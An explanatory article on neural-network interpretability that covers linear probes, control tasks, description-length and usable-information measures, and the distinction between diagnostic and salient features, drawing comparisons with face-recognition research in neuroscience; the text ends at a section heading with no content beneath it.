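# Which layers and units of a neural network carry the information that matters: probing, ablation and comparison with the brain

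## Layers, units, and the difference between diagnostic and salient features

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those steps, adjusting them little by little until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A trained network may name the animals in photographs very reliably even though nobody, including its makers, can point to the part involved in recognizing ears. Interpretability research tries to explain how such networks work, largely by finding where they hold information about a property of the input and whether the output depends on it. Neuroscientists have worked on the same problem in brains for much longer, and several of the methods and much of the vocabulary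 come from them.

### From input to output

A *unit*, also called an artificial neuron, is a single number that the network computes on the way from input to output. Its value for a given input is its *activation*. In the simplest networks, a unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Units at the same step of the computation form a *layer*, and their activations together are the layer's *representation* of the input. A layer with 768 units therefore turns each picture into a list of 768 numbers, or equivalently a point in a 768-dimensional space. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations vary with the input, so researchers look for information about the input in the activations.

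A *convolutional network*, long the standard design for images, uses *kernels*, which are small grids of weights. Each kernel slides across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position, producing a map of where a local pattern, such as a slanting edge, occurs. The kernels of the next layer slide across these maps, so each output depends on a somewhat larger patch of the original picture. The patch grows with each layer until the last layers combine everything into a score for each label. Studies of such networks commonly treat a kernel and its entire map as one unit.

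A *transformer* has no such built-in preference for neighbours. It takes in a sequence of pieces, each of them a vector (a list of numbers). For text the pieces are tokens, that is, words or parts of words. For pictures, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches and treated each patch as a token. A picture 224 pixels wide and high gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. In their smallest model each patch becomes a vector of 768 numbers, which 12 layers then revise. Every layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, and any position can draw on any other. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small network of the simple kind described above, and it works on each position separately. If $z_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors that enter layer $\ell$, then, apart from a rescaling step before each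 block, the layer computes

$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}(z_{\ell-1}), \qquad z_\ell = z'_\ell + \text{MLP}(z'_\ell).$$

The plus signs mean that each block adds something to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. After any layer, the vector at a position is the original vector for that token or patch plus everything the blocks have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream* and describes blocks as "reading" from it and "writing" to it. By 2026 this had become the common way to think about transformers in interpretability, according to *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing facts in language models.

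Information added to the residual stream stays there until a later block cancels it, so finding a feature at layer 9 does not show that layer 9 computed it. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no privileged basis. If the whole space is rotated, and every weight matrix that touches it is rotated to match, the outputs stay exactly the same. The individual numbers in the stream therefore have no special standing, and it often makes more sense to ask which direction or subspace (a set of directions) carries a feature than which unit does.

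A classifier needs one vector for the whole picture rather than one for each of the 196 patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues therefore added an extra vector at the start of the sequence, the class token or *CLS token*, an idea borrowed from the language model BERT. It corresponds to no patch and starts out the same for every picture. Attention moves information from the patches into it, and the final classifier uses only its last state. Locating information in a transformer therefore means specifying both the layer and the position in the sequence. At a middle layer, for example, an object's colour may be clear in the vectors for the patches that cover it but missing from the CLS token.

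### Diagnostic features and salient features

A *feature* here is a property of the input that activations may encode, such as the colour of an object or whether a verb is singular or plural. A network's design specifies its layers and units but not its features, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats features as hypotheses about the variables that a model uses.

Suppose a network has to sort pictures of objects into triangles and squares. The objects are also red or blue, and all four combinations are equally common. This is a simplified version of the images that Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated by combining ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. Shape is a *diagnostic* feature in this task because its value helps to determine the correct answer. Here shape is enough on its own, and colour doesn't help. In *On the Foundations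 of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) measure this difference by *predictivity*, which is how reliably a feature indicates the correct label in the training data. The predictivity of shape is 1, and that of colour is 0.5, which is chance.

How diagnostic a feature is depends on the task and on the set of pictures. If the network had to sort the same pictures by colour instead of shape, colour would be diagnostic and shape would not. If nine in ten triangles were red and nine in ten squares were blue, the predictivity of colour in the shape task would rise to 0.9, even though being red has nothing to do with being a triangle.

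Colour is, however, a *salient* feature, meaning that it is easy to extract or accounts for much of the variation in a layer's activations, whether or not it helps with the task. A network can recover the colour of a large red object from almost any few of its pixels, while shape depends on how edges relate to each other across the image. Hermann and colleagues call this ease of extraction *availability*, and in one experiment they increased it simply by making an object cover more of the image. A feature can be both salient and diagnostic, but the interesting cases are features that are only one of the two.

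### Presence, share and use

Whether a feature is present in a layer, how much of the layer's activity it takes up, and whether the network uses it are separate questions. They are easy to confuse because a feature that takes up most of a layer's activity seems as though it must be there for a reason. A hypothetical layer with two units is enough to show the difference.

Let $c$ be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let $s$ be +1 for a triangle and −1 for a square. Unit A takes the value $3c + s$ and unit B the value $3c - s$. The network answers "triangle" whenever A is greater than B.

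| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | A − B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | 4 | 2 | 2 | triangle |
| Red square | 2 | 4 | −2 | square |
| Blue triangle | −2 | −4 | 2 | triangle |
| Blue square | −4 | −2 | −2 | square |

The network sorts every picture correctly. Both features are present in the layer, in the sense that one can recover them from the activations without error. The sign of either unit gives the colour, and the difference between the two units gives the shape. Each unit has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10, of which colour accounts for 90% and shape for 10%, so a plot of the activations would show two well-separated clouds, one red and one blue. But the answer depends only on A − B, which equals $2s$ and so does not involve colour. Reversing the sign of $c$ inside the layer therefore changes no answers, while reversing the sign of $s$ changes all of them.

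Trained networks can show the same imbalance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of a string of bits, one easy and one hard, and got both right on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%. The network needed both features, whereas the larger signal in the two-unit layer is useless, so a feature's share of the activity is a poor guide to its importance.

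Later layers may instead discard the colour information present in earlier ones. A network trained on the lopsided collection, in which most triangles were red, may also come to rely on colour. It would then make mistakes on a balanced set of pictures, where colour is no longer diagnostic.

To test whether a feature is present, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the feature from the activations of a frozen network. The probe's accuracy is the feature's *decodability*. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) rightly classes probing as a correlational method, since a probe could read colour from the two-unit layer whether or not the network used it. To test whether the network uses a feature, researchers change how the layer encodes it and measure how much the output changes. The size of that change is the feature's *causal use*. Lampinen and colleagues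 say that a pattern of activity represents something only if the content can be decoded reliably and interfering with the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. This sense of "representation" is narrower than the one given above, which covers all the activations of a layer, whatever they do.

### Where the words come from

The term "diagnostic" reached this field from the psychology of similarity. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), Tversky modelled the similarity of two things by weighing the features they share against the features that distinguish them. He weighted each feature by its salience, which depends on intensity and diagnosticity. Intensity, such as the brightness of a light or the saturation of a colour, stays much the same across contexts. Diagnosticity is the importance of the classifications based on a feature, and it depends on the set of objects under consideration.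 The feature "real" is useless for classifying actual animals because they all share it, but it becomes useful if the set also includes a centaur and a mermaid.

His usage therefore differs from the one here, where "salient" is closest to what he called intensity, and diagnosticity is separate from salience rather than part of it.

Tversky also predicted that if the set of objects changes which features are diagnostic, it should change judgments of similarity too. He asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. Tversky's explanation was that Norway and Sweden now formed a group, which left Austria with Hungary. A simpler explanation is that Norway resembles Sweden, so some people who would have chosen Sweden chose Norway instead.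 *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* (Evers and Lakens, 2014) reports two pre-registered replications with an average effect of 4.75%, but no sign of any effect once this substitution was ruled out. The psychological claim is therefore in some doubt. The definition of a diagnostic feature still holds, because whether a feature helps to classify a set of objects is a fact about the set and doesn't depend on how people judge similarity.

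Hermann and Lampinen applied the term to networks when they asked whether a network becomes sensitive to diagnostic features by enhancing them or by suppressing the rest, and they found some of each. The similarly named *saliency map* is an image that marks which pixels of one input most affected the network's output. It identifies locations in the input, and a feature that is salient in the sense used here may not show up on it.

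### Specialisation, and two tools from neuroscience

*Functional specialisation* means that different parts of a system do different jobs. In a *hierarchy*, the jobs are also ordered, and later stages work on the results of earlier ones. *Modularity* is a stricter condition than specialisation. For networks, "module" here means a set of units or a subspace that supports one function and can be damaged without much harm to other functions. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined modules somewhat differently. As *Domain Specificity vs. Domain Generality* summarises, his modules respond quickly and automatically to a limited set of stimuli, whereas speed is not part of the definition for networks.

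The standard brain example is face recognition. To find the regions involved, neuroscientists use a *functional localiser*, a contrast between two sets of stimuli. A volunteer lies in a scanner and looks at faces and at objects while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity in thousands of small cubes of tissue, or voxels. The fusiform face area is a patch on the underside of the brain that responds more to faces than to objects. Marvi, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) explain in *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* that such regions lie in roughly the same place in nearly everyone, but their exact position varies too much to find from anatomy alone, so each person needs a scan. Within the area where a region usually lies, the researchers took the 10% of voxels with the strongest contrast, then measured how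 selective those voxels were on separate runs of data. If they had used the same data for both steps, some voxels would have been chosen because of noise, and that noise would have made them look more selective than they are.

A localiser shows that a region responds more to faces, but not why. *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* describes an ongoing dispute between researchers who think the area is specific to faces and others who attribute its response to a lifetime of practice with faces. A localiser also does not show that face recognition would fail without the region, which requires evidence from damage to it.

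People with prosopagnosia, which often follows an injury to this part of the brain, cannot recognise faces. Some of them still recognise objects, which suggests separate mechanisms but does not establish them. Human faces all have the same parts in the same arrangement, and *The man who mistook his neuropsychologist for a popstar* raises the objection that faces may just be very difficult objects, so that mild damage to one general system affects them first. A patient with the opposite problem answers this objection. In *What is special about face recognition?*, Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann (1997) carried out nineteen experiments with CK, a man whose head injury had left him badly impaired at recognising objects. He recognised upright, intact faces as well as the control participants did, even when the faces were disguised or drawn as cartoons. If faces were merely harder objects, his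 injury would have impaired his recognition of them too. This pattern is called a *double dissociation*, in which damage to one part of the brain impairs task A but spares B, and damage to another part impairs B but spares A.

The separation is not complete, however. Moscovitch and colleagues found that CK did far worse than the controls when faces were upside down or broken into pieces, and concluded that the object system normally helps process faces that the face system cannot handle. The evidence is also less clear for people with lifelong prosopagnosia. Gerlach and Starrfelt had earlier found trouble with both faces and objects in ten such people. *Evidence for a Classical Dissociation between Face and Object Recognition* (Gerlach and Starrfelt, 2024) then reported evidence of a dissociation in a new group of 21.

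Researchers can apply both tools more easily to a network, since they can damage any part and then restore it. The two-unit layer shows why they need both. A localiser that contrasts triangles with squares would pick out unit A, whose average activation is +1 for triangles and −1 for squares. If researchers set A to zero, the network outputs "triangle" whenever B is negative, which happens when the object is blue, so it misclassifies half of the triangles and half of the squares. Removing A does no more harm to triangles than to squares, even though A is more active for triangles, because the network now sorts by colour instead of shape.

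## Reading features out of layers with probes

A *linear probe* is the simplest classifier that can read a feature out of a layer. For each possible label, it multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results, and it picks the label with the highest total. It can find only features that lie along particular directions in the layer's activations, as colour and shape do in the two-unit layer. A probe with hidden layers of its own can find more, but a high score from it is weaker evidence about the network, because the probe may have computed much of the feature itself.

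### Fitting a probe at every layer

Take a network with 12 layers and a collection of pictures whose objects are red or blue. A researcher freezes the network's weights, runs the pictures through it, and saves the activations $h_\ell$ of layer $\ell$ for each one. The probe for that layer computes

$$p = \text{softmax}(W h_\ell + b),$$

where $W$ has one row of weights for each label, $b$ adds a constant for each label, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities that sum to 1. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the *cross-entropy*, which is the average of $-\log p(\text{correct label})$. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on pictures that played no part in the fitting, and repeats the procedure with a new probe for every other layer. Plotting accuracy against depth gives a *layer profile* for colour. For a linear probe the training problem is convex, meaning that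 the search cannot get stuck in a solution that only looks best locally, so a difference between two layers is unlikely to come from bad luck in training the probes.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image networks. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, credit two groups working on language with the same idea that year. Early layers of an image network can have hundreds of thousands of units, so Alain and Bengio fitted some probes to 1,000 randomly chosen units and others to the average of each kernel's map. Both shortcuts can distort the profile of probe accuracy across layers. Averaging a map discards where a pattern occurred, and 1,000 units are a quarter of a layer with 4,000 units but less than 1% of one with hundreds of thousands.

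The main test used ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. A probe on the input got 99% of held-out pictures wrong. The error fell to 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last. It rose only once between blocks, by one percentage point. Training rewards the network only for making the classes separable at its final layer, so the steady improvement in earlier layers is a by-product.

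It may seem odd that deeper layers do better, since a layer cannot add information about the picture. If $X$ is the label, $Y$ the activations of one layer and $Z$ those of the next, the *data processing inequality* holds that

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another when there is no limit on computation. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of its data in hexadecimal code. A person could in principle decode the printout, but not in time to run away. The rise in a layer profile likewise shows a feature becoming easier to extract with a weighted sum. It doesn't show that the feature was absent from the layers before.

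Probes can also reveal a fault that doesn't show in the network's accuracy. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 layers, too deep to train normally, and added a shortcut past the first half. The network then learned to classify handwritten digits, but the probes found no useful signal in the bypassed half.

### Features other than the training label

The class label is a special case because it is the only feature that training directly rewards. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared it with an unlabelled feature. They trained ResNet-18 networks on a tenth of ImageNet, then probed for whether a picture showed a snake, which covers 17 of the classes, and whether it contained a boundary between a finely detailed region and a smooth one, such as fur against a plain background. The snake probe kept improving toward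 the output. The boundary probe did best in the middle layers, and Konz and colleagues suggest that later layers absorb such boundaries into features closer to the class labels. They tested the boundary probe on only 20 pictures, so one picture changes its accuracy by five percentage points, but averaged over five networks, the two probes' accuracy changes across the layers in clearly different ways.

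ELMo, a language model from 2018, is a similar case. It has a layer of word embeddings (vectors that represent words regardless of context) and two further layers that take in the rest of the sentence. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from the first of these context layers and 96.6% from the second. So a feature can become harder to read with depth even in a network that works well. But the gap is only 0.6 points, and it depends on what the probe is doing.

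### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe, like the network, learns from labelled examples. If a layer keeps its inputs distinguishable, a large enough probe with enough examples can learn any labelling of them, even if the network has done nothing useful towards it. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that could learn to match the vector for "walk" with the label "verb" without detecting anything about the word's role in the sentence.

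Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a *control task*, which has the same inputs and the same possible labels as the real task, but labels that mean nothing. For parts of speech, they drew one of 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. The measure of interest is the *control-task gap*,

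$$\Delta = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Hewitt and Liang call this quantity selectivity, a word also used for a unit's preference for one category. On ELMo's first context layer, the linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a gap of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points, so almost all of its improvement was in memorising the control task's arbitrary labels. With 10 hidden units instead, the probe still scored 97.2% on the real task, and the gap widened to 16.6 points. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, switches off random units during training, but it made almost no difference.

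The same method works for pictures if something, such as the object photographed, takes the place of the word. Suppose researchers photograph 200 toys from 50 angles each and probe a layer for whether a toy has wheels. Half of the toys have wheels, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. For the control task, the researchers toss a coin for each toy and give all 50 of its photographs the result as their label. They set aside some photographs of every toy for testing. All numbers in this table are invented.

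| Probe | Wheels | Coin tosses | Control-task gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Two hidden layers | 94% | 91% | 3 points |

The linear probe's 90% accuracy is better evidence that the layer encodes whether a toy has wheels than the larger probe's 94%. The larger probe can learn an arbitrary label for nearly every toy, so its 94% might come from memorising which toys have wheels. The linear probe does little better than chance on the coin-toss labels, so its 90% must come mostly from something that toys with wheels have in common in this layer.

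A more direct check is to fit both probes on 150 of the toys and test them on the other 50, where a memorised list is useless. If the larger probe still scored 94%, it would have learned something general about wheels, and its small control-task gap would have been misleading. The gap measures how well a probe can memorise, so it can't show whether the probe did so on the real task.

Others have criticised the control tasks themselves. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve Hewitt and Liang's version almost perfectly. The table returns the tag each word had in the training set and guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. In real language, the word alone doesn't always determine the tag, since "walk" can be a verb or a noun. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on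 a control task comes from the probe alone. Accuracy on the random tags fell substantially when the probe read an untrained network instead of a trained one, so how easily a probe can memorise also depends on the layer it reads.

Hewitt and Liang's linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly less accurately from ELMo's second context layer than from its first, but its accuracy exceeded its control-task accuracy by more (31.4 points against 26.0). They suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer because it is closer to the embeddings, and that this helps the probe guess parts of speech. If so, the second layer may represent parts of speech at least as well as the first, despite the lower accuracy.

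### Description length and usable information

A probe's accuracy does not measure how difficult the labels were to learn from the activations. Probes on two layers may both reach 97%, one after a few hundred training examples and the other after a million. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difficulty as the fewest bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver when both already have the activations.

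In the *online code*, the sender divides the labels into blocks that end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. There are $K$ possible labels, and the first block goes without any compression, at $\log_2 K$ bits a label. Both sides then train the same probe on that block. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, so a label to which the probe gave high probability costs few bits. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and the process continues to the end. The total is

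$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $x$ stands for the activations, $y$ for the labels and $\theta_i$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. A feature with a simple pattern in the activations has a short code because the probe learns it early. Voita and Titov also used a second code, which charges directly for the complexity of the probe, and the two gave similar results.

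In the clearest example, a probe with two hidden layers was trained on ELMo's embedding layer. It scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random tags, so by accuracy alone, the layer seems to encode the random tags better. The online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones, which indicates that the layer encodes the real tags better, as expected. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but their description length was never shorter.

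However, description length and the control-task gap sometimes rank layers differently. The real tags took 96 kilobits from ELMo's first context layer and 115 from the second, so the first layer ranks higher by description length, though the second ranks higher by the control-task gap. Parts of speech are easier to learn from the first layer, but so are the identities of words, which lowers that layer's control-task gap. Neither ranking is simply the correct one, so a claim that one layer represents a feature "better" should specify the measure used.

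*V-information*, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed, makes the dependence on the probe part of the definition. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of probes allowed, for example all linear ones. The uncertainty about the feature $Y$ that remains after the best of them has seen the activations $X$ is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right],$$

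where $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that probe $f$ gives to the true value and $\inf$ picks out the lowest achievable average. Writing $\varnothing$ for no input at all, the usable information is the reduction in uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, the data processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which a reader can't use until someone decrypts it. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) explains that an estimate requires training only two models, one that sees the input and one that doesn't.

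The two-unit layer shows the same effect. Suppose the feature is whether a picture shows a red triangle or a blue square, which equals the product of colour and shape, $c \times s$. The activations identify each of the four pictures, so they fully determine the feature. But if all four pictures are equally common, the linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives each a probability of one half, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. For probes with a suitable hidden layer, it is one bit. If a later layer had a unit that computed $c \times s$, a linear probe could extract the whole bit there.

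### Correlated features

A probe can still read the wrong feature. In the lopsided collection, colour matches shape nine times in ten, so a probe trained to read shape could score 90% on a layer that carried only colour. Its control-task gap might also be large.

One remedy is to change the colours in the test set. If red and blue are equally common among the test triangles and among the test squares, the accuracy of a probe that relies on colour falls from 90% to 50%. If the researcher reverses the colours, so that nine in ten triangles are blue, it falls to 10%. A low score doesn't prove that the layer lacks information about shape, though. A probe trained on pictures in which colour usually predicts shape may have learned to use colour because it was easier to detect. The researcher should therefore balance the colours in the training pictures too.

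Sometimes this is impossible, because the correlation comes with the data. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a way to subtract the known feature instead. Let $B$ be that feature and $\phi(X)$ the activations of a layer. The researcher trains one probe on $B$ alone and another on $B$ together with the layer, and computes

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi(X) \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, \phi(X)).$$

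In the lopsided collection, the uncertainty about shape is one bit, and knowing the colour reduces it to about 0.47 bits. A layer that carries only colour therefore provides 0.53 bits about shape on the ordinary measure, but no information about shape beyond what colour already gives. A layer that also makes shape easy to read provides the remaining 0.47 bits. This method works only for correlated features that the researcher has thought of and can label.

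### The untrained network as a baseline

Even a network with random weights transforms its input and may make it easier to classify. In one of Alain and Bengio's networks for handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before the network was trained. So a probe's high score on a trained network may have little to do with that training.

The standard check is to fit the same probes to a network of the same design with random weights and compare the results. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and ran them through an untrained version of the layers above. The linear probe scored 96.3% on parts of speech, almost the same as the 96.6% from ELMo's second trained layer. But the control-task gap was 20.6 points for the untrained version and 31.4 for the trained one, which suggests that the probe relied more on recognising words when the layer was random.

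Voita and Titov found the same pattern with description length, using a different probe and a larger set of texts. Accuracy on parts of speech seemed only modestly higher for the first trained context layer (97.8%) than for a random one (95.7%), but the trained layer's online code was 192 kilobits, compared with 294 for the random layer. Code length was the same at both depths for the random layers but differed for the trained ones. Both studies left the trained embeddings in place, so their baselines show what training the later layers added, but not what a wholly untrained model would contain.

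### Telling diagnostic features from salient ones

A probe study can combine these checks to tell whether a feature is easy to read because the task needs it or because it is easy to extract from any picture. The study must first *cross* the two features, so that knowing one does not help predict the other. The balanced pictures of triangles and squares meet this requirement, as do Hermann and Lampinen's artificial images.

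The researcher trains a network to name the shape, then fits a colour probe and a shape probe at every layer, using the same kind of probe and the same number of new pictures for both. The researcher also probes several untrained copies of the network in the same way. Because colour and shape are crossed in the data, the shape probe cannot use colour to predict shape. The untrained copies show how readable each feature is before the network has learned anything, which is a rough measure of the feature's availability.

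If colour is salient but not diagnostic, it should be easy to decode from the untrained copies, and there is no obvious reason why training on shape would make it easier. Probe accuracy for shape should start lower and rise above the untrained baseline, most likely in the later layers. Training a second network to name the colour in the same pictures makes the test much stronger, because only the task differs. If accuracy for shape rises only in the network trained to name shapes, the task must be the cause.

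Accuracy can't show whether training strengthened or weakened a feature if probes score close to 100% at every layer of every network, as they may for colour. Measuring description length helps, as does fitting the probes on far fewer examples. The design still establishes only what is readable and what training changed, not what the network uses.

### Layer profiles in recent work

In their interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the first period of popularity for probes to 2016–2019. Researchers still use probes widely, and three projects from 2026 show how much a profile across layers depends on what researchers try to read out.

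Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did without labels altogether. They asked how much of a layer's own input a probe can reconstruct from its output. For each convolutional layer, they took the small patches that its kernels read, computed the output for each patch, and fitted a linear decoder to recover the patch. Their score is

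$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the patches}},$$

so 1 means perfect recovery. They did this with the layer's trained weights, with random weights, and with weights trained together with the decoder for the sole purpose of reconstruction. This last encoding gives an idea of how much a layer of that width could preserve.

In seven of nine ImageNet networks, the score with trained weights fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers whose kernels cover more than one position. The amount a layer compresses its input predicted the score better than depth did. Spiridonov and colleagues measured this compression by dividing the number of directions that hold 98% of the variance in the layer's input by its number of kernels. The higher this ratio, the lower the score. The ratio accounts for a spike in ResNet-50, where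 four similar layers in a row scored 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The second layer's ratio was about half that of its neighbours.

Spiridonov and colleagues examined 13 networks, including four trained on smaller pictures. In 10 of the 13, trained weights preserved less of the input than random ones. The average differences run from −0.103 to +0.039, and three of the ten negative ones are smaller than 0.01 in size, which the researchers regard as within the decoder's margin of error. Some of their larger decoders failed a check they had set in advance, because those decoders fitted shuffled patches too well. Even so, the difference between trained and random weights had the same sign with the largest decoder as with the linear one in 18 of 20 comparisons.

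A reconstruction score also gives more weight to features with more variance. A decoder that recovered only colour from the two-unit layer would reach an $R^2$ of 0.9 while missing shape, the only feature the network needs. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a layer has kept the information the network needs, and a drop in the score may mean that the layer has discarded something useless.

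In *Categorize Early, Integrate Late*, Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a speech network's architecture determines which layers carry which features. They fitted linear probes to 17 Transformers and 7 Conformers, which add a convolution to each block and so favour patterns close together in time. For each feature, they recorded the depth at which the probe did best. They conclude that Conformers identify the speaker's gender and the phonemes (the sounds that distinguish words) in early layers, while Transformers identify phonemes, accent and duration in later layers.

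But 12 of the 17 Transformers are versions of one system, OpenAI's Whisper. The last two columns of this table give separate averages for the Whisper models and the rest, calculated from Roll and colleagues' figures for individual models. Each entry is a percentage of the network's depth.

| Feature | Conformers (7) | All Transformers (17) | Whisper (12) | Other Transformers (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
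| Gender | 16% | 28% | 34% | 15% |
| Phoneme | 21% | 49% | 57% | 31% |
| Accent | 35% | 57% | 67% | 34% |
| Duration | 70% | 53% | 55% | 48% |

Without Whisper, the difference in gender and accent disappears. The remaining difference in phonemes comes largely from one model that peaks at 90%, while three of the other four peak at 16% or earlier. Roll and colleagues acknowledge that Whisper's training delays gender and accent, but maintain that the architecture sets the basic pattern. Five other Transformers are too few to settle this, and Whisper's training seems at least as good an explanation. They also warn that some of the Transformers process the sound with convolutions before the first probed layer, so the probes could have missed early sorting.

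The best layer to probe also depends on the feature or task the probe predicts. Many studies of vision transformers probe only the final layer. In *Revealing Task-Dependent Layer Relevance via Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion*, Morik, Ciernik and colleagues (2026) instead gave a single probe access to every layer and let it learn, through an attention mechanism, how much to draw on each. They tested it on nine pretrained models and 19 image datasets. For tasks similar to the model's original training, the probe relied on the final layer. For medical and satellite images, it benefited considerably from intermediate layers, which often did well even when their activations had little in common with those of the final layer. A probe on the final layer alone would have missed features that were still easy to read a few layers earlier.

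## How training strengthens some features and suppresses others

Training a network to name shapes could make shape easier to decode, make colour and texture harder to decode, or both. Hermann and Lampinen tested this by fitting linear probes to image networks before and after training, using artificial pictures in which they controlled every feature.

### Before and after training

The first set of pictures follows a design by the psychologist David Navon. Each picture shows a large letter made of small copies of a different letter, for example a large H made of small Ts. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. The set has 3,250 pictures, with every pair of different letters shown at five positions. The second set, *Trifeature*, has 100 versions of each of the 1,000 combinations of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours described earlier, with each object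 at a random position and angle.

Hermann and Lampinen trained two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet. In AlexNet's last layers, which are *fully connected*, every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. Each network learned to name one feature, the *target*. The validation pictures included values of the other features that were missing from training, so a network that had learned to name colours on some shapes had to name them on new shapes. Hermann and Lampinen probed only the upper layers: AlexNet's last convolutional layer and the two fully connected layers after it, and the end of ResNet-50, both before and after the network averages each kernel's map.

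In the untrained networks, colour was the easiest Trifeature feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Probes decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. On the letter images, probes on the same AlexNet layer identified both shape and texture with more than 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%. Probes on ResNet-50 reached about 25%. Accuracy fell through AlexNet's fully connected layers, which Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed to as few as 29 units, so the narrowing may account for some of the drop.

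Training made the target feature easier to decode wherever decoding accuracy could still rise. It made the other features harder to decode than in the untrained network, though accuracy stayed above chance. A network trained to name shapes therefore still carried some information about colour and texture, most of it in the last convolutional layer. Anyone who reuses a trained network for a new task may find that the original training weakened a feature the new task needs.

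### When two features predict the label

In those experiments, only the target feature was correlated with the label. Hermann and Lampinen next made two features equally predictive of the label, as if every triangle were red and every square blue. A network could then learn the labels from colour, shape or both. They trained the probes on images where the two features were uncorrelated.

In both networks, one feature became much easier to decode than the other. When shape and colour both predicted the label, colour could be decoded almost perfectly from AlexNet, and shape much less accurately. In two of the three AlexNet layers, shape was harder to decode than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was easier to decode, and texture was harder to decode than before training in the last convolutional layer. So training can suppress a feature that predicts the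 label perfectly if another feature does too.

In each case, the favoured feature was the one that had been easier to decode from the untrained network. If this holds generally, a few probes on an untrained network could predict, with little compute, which features it will come to use. But the evidence from pictures covers only two pairs of features, with colour favoured in one and shape in the other.

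Hermann and Lampinen also tried an intermediate case, in which shape always determined the label and colour only tended to match it. At a matching probability of 0.5, half of the triangles were red and the rest had other colours. As this probability rose from 0.1, which means no correlation, to 0.9, colour stayed at or below its decodability in an untrained network across most of the range, and rose slightly above it only at 0.9. They had expected colour to become more decodable as the probability increased. It probably didn't because colour gives no further information about the label once the network can recognise the shape, however closely the two are correlated.

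### An easy feature against a more reliable one

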